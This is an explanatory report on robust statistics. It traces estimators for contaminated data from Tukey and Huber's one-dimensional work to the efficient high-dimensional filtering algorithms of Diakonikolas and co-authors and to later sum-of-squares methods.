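# Ilias Diakonikolas and robust statistics, from Huber and Tukey to efficient algorithms

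## What did Huber and Tukey solve, and why did their methods fail in high dimensions?

Robust statistics is the branch of statistics that deals with data that is partly wrong. The goal is often to estimate the mean or spread of a distribution from a sample. Points that come from that distribution are called inliers. The others, called outliers, may result from a misplaced decimal point, a faulty instrument or deliberate fakery. The share of the data that may be corrupt is the contamination fraction, written ε. It must be below one half, because otherwise it may be impossible to tell the outliers from the inliers.

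In 1960, the statistician John Tukey posed the problem of analyzing data with some corrupted points, for a single variable. More than fifty years later, in 2016, the theoretical computer scientist Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors published one of the first two fast methods with proven accuracy for such data when each point has many variables.

### One variable

Suppose someone measures a length five times and gets 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. The mean and the median are both 10. If a typist enters the last value as 1,020, the mean jumps to about 212 but the median stays at 10. *Robustness Meets Algorithms* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) points out that shifting one of N points by a distance t shifts the mean by t/N, so a single outlier can move the mean any distance. The median depends only on the order of the points, so an outlier above it has the same effect however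 far away it lies. Moving the median arbitrarily far requires corrupting half the sample. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of outliers it can tolerate before it becomes meaningless. This is zero for the mean and one half for the median.

A careful person would spot a value like 1,020 and throw it out. In his 1960 paper, "A survey of sampling from contaminated distributions", Tukey studied contamination that is harder to see. He took up an old dispute about how to measure spread, which Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, credits with giving rise to robustness theory. In 1914 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had recommended the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the points from their mean. R. A. Fisher correctly objected that the standard deviation, which squares the distances before averaging, is 12% more efficient when the errors follow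 a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Tukey asked what happens when the distribution is only almost normal, with a fraction 1 − ε of the points coming from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a fraction ε from N(0, 9), which has the same mean and three times the standard deviation.

One can check the answer by hand. In a large sample of n points, the relative variance of the standard deviation is (E[x⁴]/E[x²]² − 1)/(4n), and that of the mean absolute deviation is (E[x²]/E[|x|]² − 1)/n. Mixing in the wider distribution multiplies E[|x|] by 1 + 2ε, E[x²] by 1 + 8ε and E[x⁴] by 1 + 80ε. E[x⁴] grows the most and appears only in the formula for the standard deviation, so the standard deviation loses more precision. The mean absolute deviation has 88% of the standard deviation's efficiency at ε = 0 and about twice its efficiency at ε = 0.05.

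The two estimates perform equally well at ε ≈ 0.0018, or about two wide points in a thousand, too few to notice in a histogram. (Tukey put the figure at 0.018; Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, gives the correction and credits it to Huber.) Huber estimated that real data typically look like a mixture with 1% to 10% gross errors, so the textbook-optimal estimate is the worse choice on such data.

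Tukey had found the problem and recommended some repairs, including the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values before averaging. Peter Huber, a Swiss mathematician who had left category theory for statistics and arrived in Berkeley in 1961, developed a theory of which repair was best. He recalled in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002) that he had benefited from Tukey's unpublished papers, which were kept in the statistics department's coffee room, although he found their terminology baffling.

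In 1964 he published *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. It treats the problem as a kind of game. The statistician picks an estimator, Nature then picks the contamination that makes the estimator's variance as large as possible, and the best estimator is the one whose worst case is least bad. Huber's solution is the number T that satisfies

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ(x) = max(−k, min(k, x)).

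T is the value at which the signed distances from T to the data points, each cut off at k in either direction, sum to zero. If k is very large, no distance is cut off and T is the ordinary mean. If k is close to zero, only the sign of each distance counts and T is the median. Values of k in between give a compromise between the two, and the more contamination one fears, the smaller k should be. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to hold approximately.

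Huber's 1964 theory allowed only symmetric contamination, an assumption he later called "repugnant". Outliers that all lie on one side bias the estimate by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows, while random error shrinks like 1/√n. With enough data, only the bias matters, and the best estimator is the median. Huber assumed symmetry because he thought random error usually mattered more at the sample sizes and contamination rates of practical interest. He dropped the assumption in a 1968 paper on confidence limits. In *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch, 2008), he called that paper "the real thing" and said he had never been sure the 1964 theory was. Computer scientists later took up the case he had set aside in 1964, with plenty of data and outliers placed as badly as possible.

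### An error that no amount of data removes

The rest of this report uses two models of bad data. In Huber's contamination model, every data point comes from the mixture P = (1 − ε)X + εN, where X is the true distribution and N can be any distribution. An adversary picks N without seeing the sample and can only add bad points. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects the whole sample of n points and replaces up to εn of them with any points it likes. It can therefore delete the inliers that are most important for an accurate estimate. The remaining original points may also no longer be independent of each other, because the adversary saw the sample before choosing which points to remove.

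The average of n points from an uncontaminated Gaussian with d variables misses the true mean by about √(d/n), which goes to zero as n grows. Contamination introduces an error that more data cannot remove, even in Huber's weaker model. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) give a short argument for this in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the inliers come from one of two bell curves of variance 1, centred at −0.14 and +0.14. The part of either curve that lies above the other has an area of about 0.11. Inliers make up 90% of the data, so in the mixture this area shrinks to 0.9 × 0.11, or 0.1, which is the fraction of the data the adversary controls. The adversary can therefore place its 10% where the false curve is higher than the true one, producing the same mixture whichever curve is true. Even an infinite sample from that mixture contains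 no information about which curve was real, so any estimate misses one of the two centres by at least 0.14. For small ε, the same calculation gives a minimum error of about 1.25ε. Extra variables do not help, since the adversary can do the same thing along any one direction.

For a single variable, the median achieves this lower bound, so no estimator has a smaller worst-case error. The median's error is largest when all the outliers lie on the same side, say the right. The median m then satisfies 0.9 Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of N(0, 1) below m, which again gives m = 0.14. Sorting the data is enough to compute the median. Tukey and Huber's generation had therefore solved the one-variable case with an estimator that was both optimal and easy to compute.

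The unavoidable error depends on the assumptions about the inliers. If we assume only that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, it rises to order ε√log(1/ε), according to Diakonikolas and Kane. If we assume only that their variance is bounded, it is of order √ε. With no assumptions, the task is impossible, because the mean can depend heavily on a small set of points that the adversary can remove.

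### The median with many variables

A patient record or a genetic profile contains many numbers. Let the dimension, d, be the number of variables measured for each data point, and let the error be the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean. Ideally, the error would be dimension-independent, meaning that its bound depends on ε and does not grow with d. Sorting no longer works because points in a plane have no natural order, so one has to define "the middle" of the data.

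The obvious extension of the median to d dimensions is to take the median of each variable separately, but its error can grow in proportion to √d. Suppose the inliers come from N(0, I), meaning d independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1 each, and 10% of the data are outliers, all placed at the point (1, 1, ..., 1). Each variable then presents the one-dimensional problem from before, with 10% of the values on the right, so each coordinate of the estimate is off by about 0.14. No method that treats the variables one at a time can do better. By Pythagoras, the estimate is about 0.14√d from the true mean. This distance is 1.4 for d = 100 and 14 for d = 10,000, where the estimated Gaussian and the true one hardly overlap.

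Each outlier in this example lies at distance √d from the true mean, about as far as a typical inlier, so throwing out the most distant points would not catch them. The plain average does slightly better here than the coordinate-wise median, with an error of 0.1√d. But moving the outliers further away could make the average's error arbitrarily large, while the median's error never exceeds 0.14√d in Huber's model.

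The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, depends less on the choice of axes. In effect, every data point pulls on the estimate with the same force, however far away it is. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the error can still be of order ε√d if the outliers all lie off in one direction. In a rough balance of forces, the outliers pull together with total force ε, while the inliers, about √d away, pull in all directions and nearly cancel. When the estimate has moved by t, the inliers pull it back with a total force of only about (1 − ε)t/√d. For ε = 0.1, the forces balance at t ≈ 0.11√d, which is barely better than the coordinate-wise median.

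Tukey's own answer dates from 1975, and it does work. He began by giving each possible centre a depth. Draw a flat cut through a point η (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and count the share of the data on one side, including the cut itself. The depth of η is the smallest share one can get by turning the cut in every direction. In symbols, as in course notes from the University of Washington,

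depth(η) = min over all unit vectors v of the share of points X with ⟨X − η, v⟩ ≥ 0.

A point outside the cloud of data has depth 0, because some cut through it leaves all the data on one side. The Tukey median is the deepest point. If a region ties for deepest, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2016), in *Computation of robust statistics*, take its centre of gravity as the median.

Measuring depth in every direction removes the factor √d, as a short proof shows. The inliers are again Gaussian, with ε = 0.1 and a very large sample. Any cut through the true mean has half the inliers on each side, so the true mean has depth at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, wherever the outliers are. The Tukey median is the deepest point, so its depth is also at least 0.45. If it lies at a distance r from the true mean, a cut through it at right angles to the line joining the two points leaves a share 0.9 × (1 − Φ(r)) of inliers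 and at most 0.1 of outliers on the side away from the true mean. This total must be at least 0.45, so r can be at most 0.28. The bound doesn't depend on d, so it is still 0.28 for d = 10,000, where the coordinate-wise median could miss by 14.

The argument fails when ε reaches one third. In 1992, David Donoho and Miriam Gasko showed that the Tukey median has the same breakdown point of one third for symmetric data, but a guarantee of only about 1/(d + 1) for data of arbitrary shape. Mengjie Chen, Chao Gao and Zhao Ren later proved that its error with n points is of order √(d/n) + ε, and that no estimator has a better rate in Huber's model. The first term comes from having only n points and is present even when the data are clean, while the second comes from the contamination and remains however large n is. The high-dimensional problem therefore had a statistical solution from 1975 on.

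### What it costs to compute

Depth is hard to compute in high dimensions because it depends on cuts in every direction. If we put the origin at a candidate point and slide each data point along its ray onto a sphere around the origin, every cut through the origin divides the sphere into two hemispheres. The side with the fewest points lies opposite the hemisphere with the most, so finding the depth of even one point requires finding the fullest hemisphere. In *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978), Johnson and Preparata proved that a discretized version of this problem is NP-complete when both the number of points and the dimension can vary. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the input unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

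Johnson and Preparata did give a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed dimension d, but it is of limited help because the number of ways to split n points by a cut through a given centre grows in proportion to n^(d−1). With 1,000 points and six variables, there are already more than 10¹³ splits to consider for a single candidate centre.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that uses fewer directions. It takes the ordinary median of the data along each direction in a fine net over the sphere, then solves a large linear program to find a point consistent with all these medians. Its error is of order ε, and it needs only about d/ε² data points. But the number of directions in the net must grow exponentially with d. If the net had 2^d directions, a dataset with 100 variables would require about 10³⁰ of them.

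Robust estimators of the data's spread are also hard to compute. Peter Rousseeuw's minimum volume ellipsoid, from 1985, is the smallest ellipsoid that contains at least half the points. Its centre estimates the mean, and its shape estimates the covariance (how the variables vary together). *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) notes that this estimator has the highest possible breakdown point and that its estimates rescale and rotate with the data. Computing it exactly is NP-hard. Rousseeuw's minimum covariance determinant, also well known, uses the half of the data whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. *The complexity of computing the MCD estimator* (2004) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for it in fixed dimension and proves that the problem is NP-hard when the dimension varies. Bernholt's *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute*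 (2006) extends the hardness results to nine estimators, which include most of the classical robust methods for regression and scatter.

Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote that they knew of no one who had computed the Tukey median or the minimum volume ellipsoid for a moderate-sized dataset with more than six dimensions.

That remark is about exact computation. Statisticians knew their estimators were slow to compute exactly, so they wrote heuristics, which often work well. A typical one for the minimum volume ellipsoid draws d + 1 points at random, fits an ellipsoid to them, inflates it until it covers half the data, and repeats this many times, keeping the smallest result. The method depends on drawing at least one set without outliers. With 10% contamination, a draw is clean 31% of the time when d = 10, about once in 42,000 tries when d = 100, and about once in 1.6 billion when d = 200.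 More refined versions improve each draw before evaluating it, but they have no guarantee. Bernholt constructed a dataset on which a standard routine in the statistics language R, for a regression estimator called least trimmed squares, finds a correct answer with probability below 0.0001. Such a dataset is weak evidence about how the routine performs on ordinary data, but it matters more if someone is choosing the outliers on purpose.

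Huber wrote little about computing cost, although he had programmed a vacuum-tube computer in Zurich in 1956. His clearest remark on it is in his 2009 paper, which lists three drawbacks of least median of squares, a regression method that minimizes the median of the squared errors. One drawback is that the computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The other two are statistical, and so was his main objection to estimators of this type. He thought the pursuit of the highest possible breakdown point produced unstable methods, and he called uncritical insistence on it "just as foolish" as using a method with hardly any protection. So Huber, at least, did not regard the lack of efficient algorithms as the field's central problem.

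The two subjects had once been very close. Huber told Buja and Künsch that around 1968 he, Frank Hampel and Volker Strassen held joint seminars in Zurich on robustness and on computational complexity. Strassen was then moving from probability into the theory of computation. He and Huber wrote a paper on robust tests, but by the time Huber had a draft, Strassen had lost interest in the topic.

Each hardness result also covers only one estimator on worst-case datasets. If P ≠ NP, for example, no fast algorithm can find the exact Tukey median of every dataset. But estimating the mean of a Gaussian from data that are 90% clean requires only a point within a small multiple of ε of the true mean, and an algorithm can exploit the fact that most of the data come from a Gaussian. The proofs don't rule out a different estimator that is just as robust on such data and fast to compute, though nobody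 had one until 2016.

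## What changed in 2016?

In April 2016, two groups working independently released the first fast algorithms that keep the error small in high dimensions when a fixed share ε of the data is corrupt. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave an error bound that does not depend on the dimension d. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gave one that grows like √(log d) and covers a wider range of distributions. Earlier fast methods, such as the geometric median, had errors of order ε√d.

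### Outliers that pull together

When contaminated data has many variables, it is impossible to find all the outliers, delete them and average the rest. Suppose the inliers come from N(0, I) with d = 100. Nearly all of them lie between 8 and 12 units from the mean, close to √100 = 10, so an outlier 10 units away in a random direction looks just like an inlier. Many such outliers together do little harm, because they pull the average in different directions and cancel out. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm only has to catch the "consequential outliers", the ones that together move the mean.

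Now suppose that 10% of the data are outliers and all of them sit at one point, again 10 units from the true mean. Together they shift the mean by 0.1 × 10 = 1. Along the line from the true mean to the outliers, the variance is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9.9

instead of 1. The 0.9 is the inliers' own spread, and the other 9 comes from the gap between the two groups.

The adversary can't move the mean far without raising the variance. To move the mean by a distance s, outliers that make up a share ε of the data must lie an average of s/ε away in that direction, which adds roughly ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. Only small shifts can go undetected. If the outliers were 1 unit away instead of 10, the variance would be 0.99, which looks ordinary, but the mean would move by only 0.1. That is less than the worst-case error of 0.14 that no estimator can avoid at this level of contamination.

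Checking for excess variance in every direction is much easier than computing Tukey's depth, although both involve every direction. The variances and covariances of the data form a d × d matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance along any direction, and the corresponding eigenvector gives that direction. Standard linear algebra algorithms compute both quickly.

### A test for the average

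Diakonikolas and Kane state the idea as a lemma that certifies the average. Let μ be the true mean and m the average of the corrupted dataset. If the top eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, then

‖m − μ‖ ≤ O(δ + √(ελ)),

where the O hides a constant that does not depend on d. In plain terms, if the data do not vary too much in any direction, their average is close to the truth. Anyone can check this condition without knowing which points are outliers.

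The number δ covers the damage an adversary can do by deleting inliers. A set of inliers is (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold along every direction after the removal of any fraction ε of its points:

- the average of the remaining points is within δ of the true mean;
- their average squared distance from the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1.

For a very large Gaussian sample and ε = 0.1, a δ of 0.2 is enough. Deleting the lowest 10% of the points along some direction moves the average by 0.195, which is less than δ. Deleting the 10% furthest from the average, counting both sides, lowers the variance from 1 to 0.62, and this change of 0.38 is less than δ²/ε, which is 0.4. More generally, about d/ε² points from a distribution with variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's are stable with δ of order ε√log(1/ε). If we assume only that the variance is at most 1 in every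 direction, δ is of order √ε. These values match the unavoidable errors for the two classes of distribution.

The proof of the lemma generalizes the 9.9 calculation. Let D be the distance between the average of the surviving inliers and the average of the outliers. Along the line joining these two averages, the variance of the whole dataset is

(1 − ε) × (inliers' variance) + ε × (outliers' variance) + ε(1 − ε)D².

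By assumption this total is at most 1 + λ. Stability keeps the inliers' variance from falling much below 1, and the outliers' variance cannot be negative, so rearranging shows that D is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The overall average lies εD from the inliers' average, which is within δ of the true mean, and adding the two distances gives the bound.

With the Gaussian figures above and a top eigenvalue of 1, the argument shows that the average is within 0.42 of the true mean, whether d is 10 or 10,000. With a top eigenvalue of 9.9, the error bound is 1.2, and the actual error in the example was 1.

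### Filtering

When the data fail the test, the top eigenvector gives a direction in which outliers stand out. Filtering uses it to clean the data:

1. Discard any points that are absurdly far from most of the others.
2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector v. If the eigenvalue is close to 1, stop and return the average.
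4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average, measured along v.
5. Remove the points with scores above a threshold and go back to step 2.

In the example, the contaminated average lies 1 unit from the true mean, and the outliers lie 9 units beyond that average. Removing everything more than 5 units from the average along v eliminates all the outliers and about 3 in every 100,000 inliers. The variance returns to 1 and the algorithm stops. If the adversary spreads the outliers over several directions, the algorithm takes more rounds.

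The threshold is hard to choose because outliers can hide among the more extreme inliers. If the inliers are Gaussian, their distribution determines roughly what share of them should lie beyond any given distance. The algorithm looks for a distance beyond which the data contain at least four times that many points, so that most of the points it removes must be outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a distance exists whenever the variance is too large. Otherwise, the outliers' tail would be nearly as thin as the inliers' everywhere, and a fraction ε of outliers with so thin a tail could add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance, which is too little for it to fail the test.

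Inliers make up less than a third of the points removed in each round. Since there are at most εn outliers, the filter removes fewer than εn inliers in total, and stability still applies to the inliers that remain. The filter takes at most d rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

If the inliers have bounded variance but possibly heavy tails, the filter cannot set its threshold by comparing the data with a Gaussian tail. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) instead choose the threshold at random in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. The outliers account for most of the total score, so the filter still removes more outliers than inliers on average. The error is of order √ε.

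Klivans, Long and Servedio had already used the top eigenvector to find outliers in 2009, when they studied how to learn a linear rule that separates two classes when some of the examples are corrupted. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, their filter removed only outliers, which led to errors that grow with the logarithm of the dimension. Awasthi, Balcan and Long improved the results for that problem in 2014 with a softer form of outlier removal, but this would not give a dimension-independent error for the mean either. The 2016 filter can cut closer to the centre of the data because it is allowed to remove some inliers.

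### Weights instead of deletions

The other algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues keeps every point but gives each a weight. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so no small group of points can dominate. The algorithm searches for weights that make the weighted variance around the true mean close to 1 in every direction. A version of the lemma then guarantees that the weighted average is accurate.

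If the true mean were known, this would be a convex problem, a type that standard methods solve efficiently. One such method, the ellipsoid algorithm, can search a set without a full description of it. It requires only a procedure that, given a bad set of weights, produces a linear inequality that the bad weights violate and the ideal weights satisfy. The ideal weights are equal on the inliers and zero on the outliers.

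The algorithm can find such an inequality without knowing the true mean. It computes the weighted average, finds the direction v with the most variance around it, and scores each point by its squared distance from that average along v. The weighted sum of the scores is linear in the weights. In the example, equal weights on all points give a sum of 9.9. The ideal weights would give only 2, which is the inliers' variance (1) plus the squared error of the average (also 1). Requiring the sum to be below some value between 2 and 9.9 therefore excludes the current weights and keeps the ideal ones.

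This works in general because, when the excess variance λ is large, the squared error of the average is at most of order ελ, so using the wrong centre changes the sum for the ideal weights by much less than λ. The ellipsoid algorithm runs in polynomial time but is slow, so filtering became the practical choice.

### From the mean to the covariance

The method so far assumes that the inliers' variance is known to be 1. To estimate an unknown covariance matrix, Diakonikolas and colleagues turn the problem into estimating a mean. If x comes from a Gaussian with mean zero, the covariance between variables i and j is the average of the product xᵢxⱼ. They therefore replace each data point with a vector of its d² products and estimate the mean of these vectors. Outliers that distort this mean must also inflate the variance of the products, which depends on fourth powers of the original data.

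It is hard to know how large that variance should be, because it depends on the covariance matrix being estimated. But for a Gaussian, the second moments determine the fourth. For example, if a single variable x has variance σ², then x² has variance 2σ⁴.

Suppose the true distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but 10% of the points are outliers at x = 5. The average of x² is then 3.4. If all the data came from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3.4, x² would have a variance of about 23. Its actual variance is about 54, so the data don't fit that Gaussian.

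If the mean is unknown too, the algorithm first subtracts data points in pairs, which cancels the mean and doubles the covariance. It estimates the covariance from these differences, rescales the data so that the variance is close to 1 in every direction, and then estimates the mean. The error is of order ε log^{3/2}(1/ε) in total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the estimated distribution and under the true one. The algorithm needs d²/ε² data points, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly the number needed for the same accuracy with clean data.

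Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the method to vectors of independent zeros and ones, and to some mixtures of distributions. Some of the error guarantees are weak. For a mixture of two distributions over zeros and ones, the error is of order ε^(1/6), which is 0.46 at ε = 0.01 before any constant factor.

### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues use the same link between a shifted mean and excess variance, but without searching for outliers in the worst direction. They first remove or down-weight very distant points, so that every outlier with much influence lies within a multiple of √d of the centre. Together, the outliers can then add at most about εd to the sum of the variances over d perpendicular directions, an average of about ε per direction. The excess therefore cannot be much larger than ε in the half of the directions with the least variance. By the s²/ε rule, the ordinary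 average is off by only about ε within that half.

The algorithm keeps the average for those directions, projects the data onto the other half, and repeats. After about log₂ d rounds, one direction remains, where it takes the median. The errors from different rounds are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras they combine to about ε√(log₂ d). As d grows from 100 to 10,000, the factor √(log₂ d) grows from 2.6 to 3.6, while √d grows from 10 to 100.

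The algorithm keeps half of the directions at each step because the direction with the most variance may not be the one in which the outliers have shifted the mean. An adversary can place a few outliers far out on both sides of the mean along one line, which inflates the variance there without moving the average, and use the rest to shift the mean along another line. Filtering removes the far outliers and then looks again for the direction with the most variance.

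Lai and colleagues' results applied to a broader class of distributions than those of Diakonikolas and colleagues. Their guarantee for the mean needs only bounded fourth moments: along any direction, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is at most a constant times the variance squared. If the variance is the same in every direction, the error is of order ε^(3/4)√(log d), and they show that no algorithm can improve on ε^(3/4) for this class. The 2016 results of Diakonikolas and colleagues covered only specific families of distributions, although the filter for bounded variance followed within a year.

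For Gaussians with an unknown covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues had the stronger result. Their error in the mean is close to order ε, relative to the largest standard deviation, while the basic bound of Lai and colleagues is of order √(ε log d). Lai and colleagues compared errors in the covariance with the largest variance in any direction, so an estimate could count as accurate and still be badly wrong in a direction where the data hardly vary. Diakonikolas and colleagues used a measure that adjusts for the spread in each direction. They also allowed a stronger adversary, one that can delete inliers after seeing the whole sample.

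### Why the Tukey median is still hard

The hardness proof for the Tukey median still holds, because the new algorithms compute a different estimator. Filtering, for example, returns the average of a cleaned dataset without calculating any point's depth.

When the inliers are well behaved, as the new guarantees assume, the Tukey median and the filtered average nearly coincide because both lie close to the true mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore describe the work as a proof of concept that the Tukey median "can be computed efficiently in a natural family of distributional models", meaning that an algorithm can efficiently find a point near it. A dataset built to encode a hard combinatorial problem has no population of inliers with a known variance, so the filter's stopping test guarantees nothing and the filter's output may be far from the Tukey median.

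### Testing the filter

The original filter was impractical. Its analysis required more data than a computer could store in high dimensions, and a direct implementation often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too conservative. In their 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced the data requirement to about d/ε² points for estimating the mean. They also measured distances from the median instead of the average, and adjusted the threshold until the filter removed between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. This adjustment is a heuristic, so the experiments tested a tuned variant of the algorithm in the proofs.

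To test estimates of the mean, they generated Gaussian data with 100 to 400 variables and 1,000 points per variable, and made 10% of the points outliers. Half of the outliers were random strings of zeros and ones. The others were zero except in the first two variables, where they took a few unusual values. Calculated from this design, the plain average should miss the true mean by about 0.8 with 100 variables and 1.5 with 400. The average of the inliers alone should miss by about 0.03 in both cases.

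The filter's error nearly matched that of the inliers' average at every dimension. The method of Lai and colleagues had the next-lowest error. The errors of the plain average, the geometric median, simple pruning and RANSAC, which fits estimates to random subsets of the data, all grew with the dimension. The researchers saw the same pattern with other kinds of outliers, but they reported no attack designed specifically against their tuned filter.

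The covariance tests used 5% outliers, up to 100 variables and 200 points per variable, because fourth moments take up so much memory. At the higher dimensions, the filter's error was about 0.0001 above the error from clean data alone, while the method of Lai and colleagues was between 0.1 and 2 above it. The filter had therefore removed nearly all the harm done by the outliers, but its estimate was still limited by the sample size, since even the clean data gave an error of roughly 0.7 with 100 variables.

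The researchers also tried real data. In 2008 John Novembre and colleagues had analysed the genes of about 1,400 Europeans and plotted each person along the two directions in which the data varied most. The plot resembled a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a version of the data with 20 variables and added roughly 150 artificial points, which made up 10% of the total.

The added points destroyed the map. Pruning did not restore it, and neither did RANSAC or three existing methods for robust principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions of variation in contaminated data. Filtering largely restored the map, as did the method of Lai and colleagues, though their version looked somewhat more stretched. The researchers preferred the map from their own filtering method but acknowledged that there was no ground truth to judge the two against.

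The filter also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat them as outliers. That may be acceptable for someone drawing the main pattern in the data, but someone studying small populations would lose the data they need.

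## How did a research community form, and what was Diakonikolas's part?

The 2016 filter needs most of the data to be good, and it uses only averages and variances. By the end of 2017, researchers at Stanford, Cornell, MIT, Princeton and ETH Zurich had found ways around both restrictions. Diakonikolas worked on the same problems, often with Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart, two of his five co-authors from 2016. The three also found strong evidence of limits on what fast algorithms can do.

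### When most of the data is bad

Suppose only 20% of the data come from the true distribution. The adversary can use the other 80% to build four copies of it with different centres. Nothing in the data reveals which of the five groups is real, so no method can return a single reliable answer. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, aimed for a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. They credit this idea, called list-decodable learning, to a 2008 paper by Balcan and colleagues, whose bounds were of little use in high dimensions. If a share α of the data is good, the list needs about 1/α entries, or five in this example.

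A list of m candidate answers is useful if someone can check a few data points by hand. Charikar and colleagues expect about log m trusted points to be enough to pick the right answer, so a few checked points could make a huge untrusted dataset usable.

If the inliers' variance is at most 1 in every direction, their algorithm has an error of order 1/√α, up to logarithmic factors. Roughly, this is because a share α of the data centred a distance s from the overall average adds at least αs² to the variance in that direction. Once an algorithm has removed or split off enough points to bring the variance down to about 1, s can be at most about 1/√α, which is 10 standard deviations for α = 0.01.

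In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that no method can do much better using only a bound on the variance. For Gaussian inliers, they reduced the error by using higher powers. A group at distance s adds about αs^(2t) to the average of the 2t-th powers, which is a known constant for a Gaussian, so s can be at most about α^(−1/(2t)). For α = 0.01, this limit falls from 10 at t = 1 to 3.2 at t = 2 and 2.2 at t = 3, ignoring constants that grow with t. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is of order √log(1/α), or 2.1 here. The extra accuracy requires more computation, because the algorithm works with matrices of about d^t rows, or a million rows for d = 100 variables and t = 3.

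The same method can separate a mixture of k Gaussians. Any one component can be treated as the good data and the others as outliers, so the list contains an estimate of every centre. The problem is hard when the centres are close together. Two points from the same d-dimensional Gaussian have a squared distance of about 2d, plus or minus a few multiples of √d. If they come from components whose centres are Δ apart, the squared distance grows by Δ². Grouping nearby points therefore works only if Δ² is larger than about √d, which means a gap of at least about d^(1/4). In 2002 Vempala and Wang reduced this to about k^(1/4) by first projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, and no one improved on that for fifteen years. Diakonikolas and his co-authors needed a gap of only k^γ, for any fixed γ > 0, though the running time rises as γ shrinks.

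*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation (2025)* addresses a remaining weakness of earlier algorithms, which produced only rough candidates. Even the best candidate, chosen using trusted data, was therefore still a rough estimate.

### Higher moments and sums of squares

Hopkins and Li (2017) also reduced the gap to k^γ in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs*, dated the same day, 21 November 2017. Researchers have since applied their technique to many other problems, including the original one, in which only a small share ε of the data is bad.

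By the same reasoning as for the variance, outliers that move the mean by s add about ε(s/ε)^t to the average t-th power of the distance from the mean. If the inliers' t-th moment is bounded, the outliers can go undetected only if s is at most of order ε^(1−1/t). At ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 for t = 2 and about 0.03 for t = 4.

The hard part is checking the higher moments in every direction. The variance along a direction v is a quadratic function of v, so an eigenvalue calculation finds its maximum. The fourth moment is a degree-four polynomial in v, and finding its maximum is NP-hard in general. Hopkins and Li instead look for a short proof that the maximum is small.

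Suppose, for example, that each variable is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Along a direction v of length 1, the fourth moment is

3 − 2(v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + ... + v_d⁴).

The part after the minus sign is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative, so the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction, and there is no need to check the directions one by one. When a sum-of-squares proof of limited degree exists, semidefinite programming, a standard type of convex optimization, can find it in polynomial time.

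Kothari and Steurer (2017), in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares*, independently built an estimator on the same idea. It searches for a repaired dataset that differs from the observed one in at most a share ε of the points and has a sum-of-squares proof that its t-th moments are bounded. The original clean sample is one solution, and any other solution shares at least 1 − 2ε of its points with it. Because both have bounded t-th moments, the points on which they differ can change the average by at most about ε^(1−1/t). The average of any repaired dataset is therefore a good estimate of the mean.

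Finding a repaired dataset exactly would take too long, so the algorithm solves an easier convex version of the problem. The argument above still applies to the solution because it uses only simple inequalities that have sum-of-squares proofs. Kothari, Steurer and Jacob Steinhardt published this work in 2018, together with the clustering method from *Better Agnostic Clustering Via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (2017).

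Hopkins and Li wrote that the 2016 algorithms of Diakonikolas and his co-authors had heavily inspired their proofs. Diakonikolas later settled a question that the sum-of-squares work had left open. The sum-of-squares estimators need inliers whose moment bounds have short proofs, and researchers could establish this only for particular families, such as products of independent variables. For other distributions with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the best fast algorithm had an error of order √ε. Many specialists suspected that some of these distributions had no short proofs.

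In *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024), Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues proved that all subgaussian distributions have moment bounds that can be certified by sums of squares. They used Michel Talagrand's theorem about random processes to show that the squares exist, without constructing them. The result immediately improved the guarantees for robust mean estimation, covariance estimation, regression and clustering.

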